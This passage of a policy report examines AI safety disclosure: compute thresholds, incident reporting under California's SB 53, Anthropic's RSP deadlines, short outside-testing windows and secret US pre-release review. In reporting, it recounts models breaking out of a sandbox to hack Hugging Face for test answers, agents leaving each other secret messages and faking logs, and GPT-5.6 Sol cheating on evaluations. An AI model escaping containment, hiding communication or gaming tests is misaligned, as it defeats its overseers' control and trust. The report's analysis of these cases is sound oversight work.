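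The investor David Sacks objected in October to a federal bill with the same threshold, which he described as written by Anthropic. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He has a point about the trend, since computing is getting cheaper and 10^25 operations will come within reach of many start-ups. A revenue test like the one in SB 53 would resolve most of his objection, because a start-up with $20 million in sales would escape the heavier duties whatever models it trained.

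Other measures also have gaps. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that laboratories pace themselves by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan objects that this measure misses everything after pretraining. According to IT之家, he found that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than all three but scored 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the stronger o3. The compute count in SB 53 does include reinforcement learning.

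A threshold based on ability would track the risk more closely, but a developer can't measure a model's ability until it has trained the model. Under the statute, California's Department of Technology is due to recommend changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department has to consider whether a developer can know before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check. A developer can estimate compute before training, but outsiders can't easily check it unless developers have to publish the figure. A line in each system card stating whether the model's training exceeded 10^26 operations would show whether the law requires the card, and would reveal little to competitors.

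### Compliance since January 2026

The most direct allegation of a breach concerned a failure to follow a framework rather than late publication. In the dispute over the missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had also violated SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. A court would have to decide what the framework meant and which document the law makes binding. A company with a separate legal framework, as Anthropic and OpenAI now have, can argue that breaking a promise found only in its voluntary framework does not violate the act.

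It is similarly unclear whether xAI complied with the 30-day rule for the unexplained framework revisions that Zhu found. A material change made after 1 January, such as the June removal of the numerical limit on lying, requires a published justification within 30 days. xAI missed that deadline if it published no justification anywhere and relies on the revised document to comply with the act.

In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53" (Mission Local, 2026). Compliance is hard to check partly because nobody outside the state government can see the confidential records. Developers send incident reports and internal-use summaries to the Office of Emergency Services through its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, and the law exempts these documents from public records requests.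 The office will publish only anonymised totals of the incidents, starting in January 2027.

The first large test of the incident deadline came in July. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). The models broke out, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. A state official told a hearing on 10 August that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

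Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why he could reach that conclusion. The three state laws define a "critical safety incident" identically, with four categories. Three require actual harm:

- stolen or altered weights that lead to death or injury
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage

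A thief could copy a company's best model, and if nobody got hurt the developer would have nothing to report.

The fourth category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think the first two conditions were arguably met. The models bypassed restrictions, although it was unclear in July whether they had tried to hide it, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking inside the sandbox, not an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena consider the third condition the hardest to satisfy because the financial damage was limited and nobody was injured. The case for deception later grew stronger, as Mission Local cites a METR investigation which found that agents had left each other secret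 messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

McCandlish instead says the Hugging Face incident falls outside the rules because of the compute threshold. He acknowledges that Anthropic doesn't know how much computing other developers use, so his explanation is hard to check. Both explanations could be true, because the incident rules apply only to frontier models and only to the four categories.

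If the incident had been reportable, the parties would next have argued about the date of discovery. According to KQED, Hugging Face noticed and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. But OpenAI had detected irregular activity by its agents as early as May. The 15-day deadline would be 5 August if counted from the announcement on 21 July, or 15 June if counted from the end of May. The period begins when the developer discovers "the critical safety incident", but the statute does not specify whether an early warning sign is enough.

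The report would have contained little, since the law requires only the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena want reports to include how the company detected the problem, how long that took and whether there were earlier signs. They also want the duty to apply before anyone is harmed, since the purpose of a report is to find out how serious an event was.

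OpenAI opposed an earlier, stricter California bill but has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). In September the governor signed two bills on independent auditing, one setting up a framework for audits and the other a state register of auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

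A state agency made further recommendations in the autumn. Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that they would cut the deadline for most incident reports from 15 days to two and require a report of any loss of control, even if it hurt no one. The recommendations are not law, and a bill that passes next year would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of both houses vote for an urgent measure or the governor calls a special session.

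### Mythos Preview and Anthropic's two clocks

Companies also set deadlines for themselves. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, commits it to publishing a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Between reports, two clocks can require an earlier publication. Version 3.0, which applied in March 2026, set them as follows:

- **Public deployment.** When Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than those in the latest Risk Report, it will publish a discussion of how the model changes the analysis. There is no grace period.
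- **Internal deployment.** Within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model poses "significant risks" above and beyond those of its public models, it will publish the same kind of discussion. Any model that Anthropic uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" automatically qualifies.

Anthropic deployed Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February. It gave access to what it called "a small set of external customers" before announcing the model on 7 April. That day it also published the system card and an Alignment Risk Update, which contained the required discussion. In the announcement, Anthropic named large launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and said more than 40 other organisations had access. It also said many partners had been using the model "for several weeks".

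The LessWrong post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required by their RSP* argues that Anthropic probably missed the first deadline. The policy doesn't define public deployment. The general public couldn't use Mythos Preview on 7 April, yet the system card cites the public-deployment clause as the reason for the risk update. The critic infers that Anthropic counts some limited releases as public deployments. If so, the critic argues, the partners' earlier access should have counted too, because a principled definition would be unlikely to include 40 organisations but exclude companies whose software runs much of the internet.

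The critic also suggests Anthropic's best defence, that the 40 organisations received access only on 7 April and that this was the public deployment. The post doesn't include a response from the company. A commenter offered a simpler defence, that "public deployment" naturally means access for the general public, and that the sentence in the system card may be left over from an older card or from when Anthropic planned a wider release. Another commenter replied that the policy would then not cover limited releases, though it covers internal and general ones. A third complained that Anthropic makes ambiguous commitments and then retreats to their narrowest meaning.

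Each definition gives a different verdict on the same dates:

| Meaning of "public deployment" | When the clock started | Publication on 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone outside Anthropic has access | Several weeks before 7 April | Several weeks late |
| The 40 further organisations have access | 7 April, if they got access that day | On time |
| The general public has access | Never, for this model | Not required by this clause |

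The middle reading is the hardest to justify, and it is the only one under which Anthropic had a duty and met it. The first fits the rule's purpose better, since a dangerous model can do harm through a few powerful customers. But the third is closer to ordinary English, and a single paragraph in a system card is weak evidence that Anthropic had adopted a broader meaning. The policy was too vague to show that Anthropic breached it.

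Under the definition of "deploy" in California's SB 53, Mythos Preview would have been deployed before 7 April, because partners were third parties with access to use it to secure their own systems. The exception would be if the primary purpose of that access was evaluation. SB 53 applied only if Mythos Preview took more than 10^26 operations to train, and Kaplan's statement about "most" models doesn't settle that for any particular model.

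The second deadline is harder to apply because it depends on when the company makes an internal decision. Thirty days from 24 February ended on 26 March, or on 25 March if the first day counts, as the critic assumes. Anthropic published 42 days after the internal deployment. It was late if it had determined in February that the model was in scope, and on time if it did so on 9 March or later. If it never made the determination, it had no deadline to miss. The policy sets no date by which Anthropic must decide, so delaying the decision would also delay the deadline.

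The critic also doubts that the model clearly met the test. Anthropic rated the risk that the model might act against its developer's intentions as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The critic consulted Claude Opus 4.6, which responded that "significant" refers to the increase over earlier models, and that Anthropic's own account of new and more worrying behaviour showed such an increase. The critic partly disagreed, because a small rise from a very low level may not be significant in absolute terms. Anthropic also used the model extensively as an autonomous agent, but whether this was "large-scale, fully autonomous research" is again a matter of judgement.

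According to a passage Claude quoted from the risk update, Anthropic was not aware of the level of risk when it first deployed the model internally. That supports a later date for the determination, and so a later deadline. It also shows why the critic wants the decision made before internal deployment. One of the risks is sabotage by a model a company already uses on its own systems, and a check a month later would come too late to prevent it.

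In version 3.1, published on 2 April, five days before the announcement, Anthropic changed the comparison from public models to models "covered by a prior Risk Report". The critic points out that the change couldn't have excused a missed deadline in March.

The critic thinks the dispute matters little to the danger from AI, except as evidence of whether a company can follow its own checklist. Anthropic could resolve it with a small change, by defining public deployment as any access outside the company, apart from testing, and requiring a written decision on scope before internal use begins. A timestamp on that decision would establish when the 30 days began without revealing the model's existence.

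Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, one of a regular series, covers an unreleased model called "Model 2". It scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The report covers events only up to 15 July, a gap of up to a month that thezvi thinks would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

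## Short testing periods and fast releases

Disclosure deadlines set when a developer must publish a safety document, but not how long anyone must test the model. Outside testers often get about a week with a model, and the developer may still be changing it while they work. A system card can therefore be published on time and still report results from a version that customers never use.

### How long outside testers get

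miclchen collected the published lengths of outside tests for models released between March 2023 and April 2026. The table shows the cases in which a named organisation had a stated period. SecureBio is a non-profit that studies biological risks, and AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.

| Model | Released | Tester | Length | Version tested, if stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | |
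| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week | |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week | Early snapshot |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Early, then final checkpoint |
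| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |

GPT-5 had the longest documented testing access among recent models. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and sent preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models suggests at least 20 working days for most tests of systemic risk. METR had 17 working days before it sent its results, and 20 before the release day only if its access continued through the last week, which neither METR nor OpenAI has made clear.

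These testing periods vary but have not steadily shortened. METR's grew from six days in 2024 to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks. AISI's fell from eight days to three working days within one winter, but two models are too few to show a trend. The figures for older models look much longer because they cover whole testing programmes, not the time any one tester had. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 seven months before launch, and testers of GPT-4o started about two and a half months before launch. The reported lengths are also imprecise, since OpenAI and METR gave different ones for the same work on o3.

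A short testing period can prevent an evaluator from reaching any result. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ten days before launch. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take much longer.

Since April, several published accounts of outside tests have left out the dates. METR (2026) reported in June on its testing of the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol but did not state how long it had for testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives detailed scores but no dates for tests by SecureBio and the security company Irregular. Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. Anthropic reported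 that another outside partner tested the model and saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox, but gave no date. It is therefore unknown whether testing periods have become shorter since the spring. Readers could tell if each card listed the first and last day of every outside test.

### Two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR published an unusually exact timeline of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model that OpenAI built for programming. All dates are in November 2025.

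| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | METR gets access to an early checkpoint |
| 5 | METR gets access to the early checkpoint's reasoning and sends OpenAI questions about the model and its training |
| 7 | METR gets a second checkpoint |
| 10 | OpenAI answers the most critical questions |
| 11 | OpenAI tells METR to treat the 7 November checkpoint as final |
| 12 | OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests |
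| 14 | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report |
| 18 | Date on OpenAI's system card |
| 19 | METR publishes its report |

METR reran its tests after the warning on 12 November, and its report uses only the new results except where it mentions an early checkpoint. If the preliminary report already contained these results, METR produced them in about three days. In either case, it had at most a week before publication.

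METR didn't have the final checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max until the fourth day of its work, and it had to restart its main tests on the ninth because of a bug. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) states that the work "spanned 2 weeks" and was "done on the locked checkpoint", meaning the final one, which together suggest two weeks of testing on the final model. The card's passage on METR's work doesn't mention the bug.

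Some of METR's evidence also came from the early checkpoint, which made six of the ten attempts at two long programming projects and produced 11 of the 81 reasoning transcripts that METR examined. The checkpoint's failures also helped METR find seven tasks that were probably faulty. When METR left those tasks out, its main estimate of the model's "time horizon" rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time.

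Neither company has explained what the bug was. If it was in the software that served the model to METR, OpenAI may well have released the same weights METR tested. If OpenAI had to change the weights, the final model differed slightly from the 7 November checkpoint. A signed test record containing the hash of the weights would have settled whether they were the same.

Another outside tester, Irregular, tested the final checkpoint but didn't have time to experiment much with compaction, a new feature that lets the model keep working after its memory for one session fills up. Irregular found the model's hacking skills similar to GPT-5's or slightly weaker. In OpenAI's own hacking tests, which let the model use up to ten sessions' worth of memory, the model clearly beat earlier ones, and OpenAI attributed the gain largely to compaction. The two sets of tests were different, so the comparison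 is rough, but Irregular's lack of time probably made the model look weaker than it was. OpenAI's internal safety advisers recommended that the company keep making sure outside tests bring out a model's full abilities.

The card's description of Apollo Research's testing appears to contain an editing mistake. It states that Apollo fully evaluated "the locked checkpoint" and then ran its priority tests on "the locked checkpoint". This makes sense only if the first phrase originally referred to an earlier version, in which case Apollo ran its full set of tests on a model that OpenAI didn't release.

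### How often developers release models

GovAI's dataset covers 375 releases by four companies over eight years, an average of about 47 a year, or just under 12 per company. These averages don't show which company releases most often or whether the pace has risen.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 73 days after Opus 4.5. Between 7 April and 9 June it published system cards for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, greeted this run of cards with the heading "Another Week Another Giant System Card". The four cards came out 21 days apart on average, which is shorter than the 28 days that 20 working days take. A tester that took the full 20 working days for every model would still have been working on one when Anthropic published the card for the next.

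The number of releases depends heavily on what counts as a new model. OpenAI's documents from 9 July to 29 September 2026 allow at least four answers:

| What counts as a release | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| A new system card | 2 | GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra |
| A new model name | 6 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna; GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna |
| A new name, or an update with its own safety document | 7 | The six models and the August update to GPT-5.6 |
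| Any of these, or a new product with its own appendix | 8 | The same seven and "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra |

The lowest count gives one release about every six weeks, and the highest gives one about every ten days. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models, and OpenAI documented GPT-6 Sol and Luna in an appendix added to the Astra card 19 days after publication. Counting names can overstate the number of releases, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two names for the same weights.

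METR can't keep up with either count. Its page *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists no reports on individual models between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, a gap of 219 days. The gap was partly METR's choice, because METR (2025) had announced that it would periodically assess the risk from a whole company instead of focusing on one model. It ran a first exercise of this kind in February and March 2026. Such an assessment can cover unreleased models and doesn't have to fit into the week before a launch. But it doesn't establish which checkpoint the company later sold, so readers would need a list of the models it covered and the date it stopped taking evidence.

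### Testing throughout development

Developers can reasonably answer that testing starts earlier than the last week before a launch. OpenAI gave the testers of GPT-4o successive snapshots at different stages of training. For GPT-5, a team of more than 70 experts at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, spent several weeks trying to break several checkpoints. By the time the final version exists, testers may know its weaknesses well and need only confirm that little has changed.

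Testing also continues after launch. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards, and it promised to keep the search running while customers used the models. On 3 August, 25 days after the card's date, it added results from a new automated attacker called GPT-Red.

To accept this argument, a reader would need a dated list of the checkpoints, the tests run on each, the scores, and an account of any training the developer did after the last outside test. An early outside test is a good guide to the final model if the score barely moves over four checkpoints, but it is nearly useless if the score jumps between the third and the fourth. Results from after launch support a claim only from the date they were produced, so the GPT-Red scores from August are not evidence of what OpenAI knew in July.

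### Small updates

A second defence is that a small update brings little new risk and so needs little new testing. METR made a careful version of this argument for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already concluded that modest improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to pose either of the two dangers it was studying: AI greatly speeding up AI research, and AI surviving on its own outside human control. The new model's time horizon was only 18% longer than GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. METR then projected the trend six months ahead, allowing for the possibility that OpenAI had had a similarly able model for 60 days. The 97.5th percentile of its estimates was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR considered anything below 20 hours too short for either danger.

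If the projection is sound, the next few models need only a quick check that they are on the trend. METR stressed that this holds only if there is no sudden breakthrough and OpenAI's assurances are true, including that it hadn't trained the model to hide its reasoning. METR did not verify those assurances independently.

GPT-5.6 Sol showed how hard the quick check can be. METR had the final checkpoint, but the model cheated on its tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours with the cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours with them discarded, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. The first figure fits the November projection, but the other two are far outside it. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement.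 It concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, partly from other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and partly from the long-term trend, which the test was supposed to check.

Small updates also add up. Four updates in a row that each lengthen the time horizon by 18% would nearly double it, and a developer could truthfully describe every one of them as minor. A new model is best compared with the last one that outsiders tested thoroughly, which may be several releases back.

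METR had defined a development step as "incremental" if the measured improvement was small, but noticed that this was circular because applying the definition requires testing the model first. It therefore planned to define future steps by inputs such as elapsed time or computing power. Readers asked to accept that an update is minor would likewise need the developer to tell them how much extra training the model had and whether its tools or safeguards changed.

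Developers also extend results from one product to another. According to 4o4-ai, OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with more computing power for each answer. That may well be right for refusals of plainly harmful requests, but it is doubtful for dangerous abilities, since OpenAI found that a single score gave too little information about GPT-5.6 and began to report its performance as a curve over different amounts of reasoning. One direct comparison of the two products on the hardest tests would be enough to support or refute the claim.

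### Repeating tests on the final version

Rerunning the important tests on the version customers will get is the most convincing answer to doubts about checkpoints. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared the published safety tests of eight developers in 2025. It noted that the final round ran on the released version for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Z.ai's GLM-4.6, but made no such note for the models from Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

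Even a "yes" can mislead, because it may apply only to the developer's own tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is on the list of four, but AISI tested an early snapshot of it. A reader who sees both facts in one system card could easily assume that AISI's results apply to the released model.

Safeguards are harder to record accurately than weights because developers often change them in the last days before a launch. With GPT-5.5, AISI needed only six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. OpenAI made changes and reported that, according to its own external testers, the launch configuration blocked every verified serious hacking jailbreak. AISI could not properly check this, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. A reader would want to see the same AISI testers try again to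 jailbreak the launch configuration.

Errors in reruns can also go unnoticed at first. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on a set of health tests 19 days after publishing them, because it had misconfigured the original runs. The Fable 5 card described a change to one test's grading that wasn't yet in the runs behind its scores, and Anthropic later corrected the card. In both cases, the published scores didn't come from the test readers thought they did.

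Comparisons between older and newer models in a card have a similar problem, because OpenAI often tests a recent snapshot of the older model instead of the one it launched. It warns that the scores may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. The result for "GPT-5.6 Sol" in the Astra card may therefore come from a different snapshot than the result in Sol's own card. If OpenAI printed a snapshot date beside each score, readers could tell whether a change came from the model or from the test.

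## Restricted releases, withheld findings and disputes over who was first

Even a rushed public release usually leaves a model name, a date and a system card. A developer that keeps a model for its own staff, opens it only to chosen partners or tests it under a code name may leave none of these. The missing records matter most when the developer later announces that the model did something important.

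### Models missing from the public record

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the proof shows that a smooth flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on it. OpenAI credited an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

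The announcement gives much clearer dates for the proof than for the model. OpenAI said the work began on 1 September and the result came on 5 September, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026). The model therefore existed by early September, but outsiders can't tell when its training ended, which checkpoint produced the proof, or whether OpenAI later sold the same weights under another name. California's SB 53 doesn't give them this information, because developers send their summaries of internal risks to the state in confidence.

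According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), OpenAI gave a limited set of organisations access to GPT-5.6 about two weeks before the general release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) dates the model's debut to 9 July, when general access began. METR published its report on the final checkpoint on 26 June, which fits a limited launch at about that time. A partner that found a serious fault on 1 July would therefore have found it before the model's usual release date. Claude Mythos Preview raised the same problem, since some partners had it for weeks before the announcement.

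**Code names.** Developers also test models on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In early May 2024 a model called "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot" appeared there. On 13 May, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o, one of its researchers confirmed that the model had been a version of GPT-4o. The early votes are evidence about that version, but customers may have received a slightly different one.

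A developer can withdraw a code-named model that scores badly, and the public may never learn whose it was. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study led by Shivalika Singh, identified 27 variants that Meta had tested privately on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Choosing the best of many variants inflates the score. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a random error of about ten points, the top score would on average be about 20 points too high.

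The site's operator knows who is behind each code name, so it could fix this with little effort. When a code name first appears, the operator would publish a hash of the developer's name, the snapshot and a random value. Six months later it would reveal every entry, including those for models their developers had withdrawn.

### US review before release

US officials see many models before the public does, and their files may be the best outside evidence of when unreleased models existed. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre has done more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It does not list those models or give dates.

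OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in 2024 and have renegotiated them, so all five major US laboratories now take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none. A published result would therefore need to state which safeguards were in place, or readers might assume it applies to the product on sale.

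On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He told agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence.

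Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". News reports often describe them as ending with the public release, which usually comes later. For GPT-5.6, the two end dates would have been about two weeks apart. Thirty days is a maximum, so a one-day review would satisfy the order.

A week after the signing, officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI would keep testing models, but outsiders would lose their main source of official results.

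The framework was due by 1 August. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July the government was still discussing benchmarks, timelines and access with the companies. On 4 August it held meetings with industry about the completed text, and companies that were not invited could only guess at its contents. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) cited three people familiar with the discussions, who said the White House did not plan to publish the framework.

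The next deadlines come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know the standards. If the companies allow it, an auditor could add a great deal to the public record by publishing a signed, dated statement of which models it examined.

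The review may be less voluntary in practice than the order suggests. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", which he compares to a secret regulatory regime. He doesn't identify the models, the dates or his sources, so the claim is hard to weigh. If he is right, some release dates partly reflect government decisions that outsiders can't see. A company whose model spent two months in review would look slower than a rival whose model passed in a week.

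### Which parts need to be secret

The best argument for secrecy is that the order is about hacking. A published benchmark would show foreign intelligence services which skills US agencies look for and which they overlook. A Semafor columnist argues that the review's real use is to give the government early knowledge of what is coming, which could help it attack and defend computer systems and is worth keeping private. He also thinks critics overestimate how much there is to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. Announcing that officials had held back a particular model would also show spies which weights were worth stealing.

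Critics mostly accept that the test questions should stay classified. Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, agrees in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026), but argues that evaluations are meant to give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims, and that people can't rely on an opinion they never see. Secrecy also invites suspicion, because an approval could be a favour to a friendly company and a refusal could be a punishment. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports a related worry that officials are deciding who gets a head start in the industry.

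De Mooy proposes the most detailed alternative. She points out that US export controls have for decades used public thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. AI developers could likewise learn from a published threshold whether their model needed review. The government would publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, and would promptly announce any restriction and its basis. She would also cap the length of a review and let the developer release the model if time ran out.

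That last proposal is the riskiest, because an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by missing a deadline. De Mooy would allow officials to extend a restriction if they named the legal authority for it, which reduces that risk but doesn't eliminate it. Published thresholds also have a drawback, because a developer can stay just below them, as she acknowledges for thresholds based on computing power.

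The case for publishing outcomes is stronger, at least for models already on sale. Their existence is already public, and companies sometimes announce the review themselves. On 21 July, for example, Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. De Mooy expects companies to advertise that a model has completed the 30-day review, but customers currently have no way to check such a claim. The government could let them check it by publishing a signed one-page statement with the model's hash, the dates of access and the outcome, without revealing any test questions. For models that never go on sale, it could publish the same statement after a few years.

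### The joint statement on cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. In the text Anthropic (2026) published, the companies say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, don't affect the new US standards designed to resist quantum computers, and pose no immediate threat to the public. They name no algorithm and say they are not publishing their methods or "exact discovery timelines".

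Outsiders have good evidence that the discovery is real. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms now in use. He described one discovery, while the companies described several weaknesses, so it isn't clear whether the two laboratories found the same thing.

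The dates are much less certain. The companies say the work took place "in recent months", and VandeHei writes that private talks between the laboratories and the administration began in the summer. The US government referred to the findings in a public warning on 2 December, so at least some of them had been made by then. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but nobody can check this without knowing when they found them.

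It is also unclear whether the work has stopped. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the laboratories to pause it and that some may not have. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP in Khaleej Times, treats the companies' remark that slowing research would not stop adversaries as an apparent sign that their tests continue. In the statement, that remark summarises an article by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, and it doesn't settle whether either company paused.

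Each company could have made a sealed record by writing down its attack on the day it was ready, adding its name and the hash of the model's weights, and timestamping a hash of the whole document. Once the documents were safe to publish, readers could have used them to check the companies' claims about whether the two weaknesses were the same, which company had a written attack first, and how long each waited before telling the government.

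The timestamps would have supported the claim that the two companies worked "separately", but would not have proved it. If Anthropic's document were dated 10 July and OpenAI's 2 August, OpenAI's researchers might still have heard a rumour in between. That would be less likely if the documents used quite different methods, and more likely if they shared an odd intermediate step. A hash of the weights would not prove that the model did the work either, since a human could have had the main idea.

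The document has to contain the attack itself. If it contained only a sentence such as "we have found a weakness in algorithm X", someone could register many such guesses and later reveal only the one that proved right. A working attack avoids this problem because experts can test it.

With a random value added, a hash reveals nothing by itself, but a public label attached to it could reveal a lot. If Anthropic had posted a hash in July labelled "weakness in a major encryption algorithm", every other laboratory would have known there was something to find. Such a hint can be useful. OpenAI said it began its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved, and it had the proof four days later. Intelligence officials had a similar fear about China, though VandeHei describes it as a fear of theft.

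The companies could have avoided the leak by keeping the timestamp private. OpenTimestamps, for example, lets the user store the finished proof until it is needed. An ordinary timestamp authority would have been a poor choice, because many sign with the same kinds of algorithm that protect the internet, and the finding might have concerned the authority's own signing algorithm.

The existence of the weaknesses was public by 5 December, so this reason for leaving out a label no longer applied. A hash in the joint statement would have had no downside and would have tied each company to a particular finding. Without one, if an outside mathematician publishes an attack on a common algorithm next March, either company could say it had found the same thing in 2026, and the public record could neither confirm nor refute this.

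Anthropic's text contains no hash, and neither company is known to have published one elsewhere. A private timestamp is still possible, as is an unlabelled entry among the thousands in Anthropic's ledger of software flaws. The US government presumably has dated reports from both companies, which could settle the matter if officials declassify them.

### Sealed envelopes, preprints and official grades

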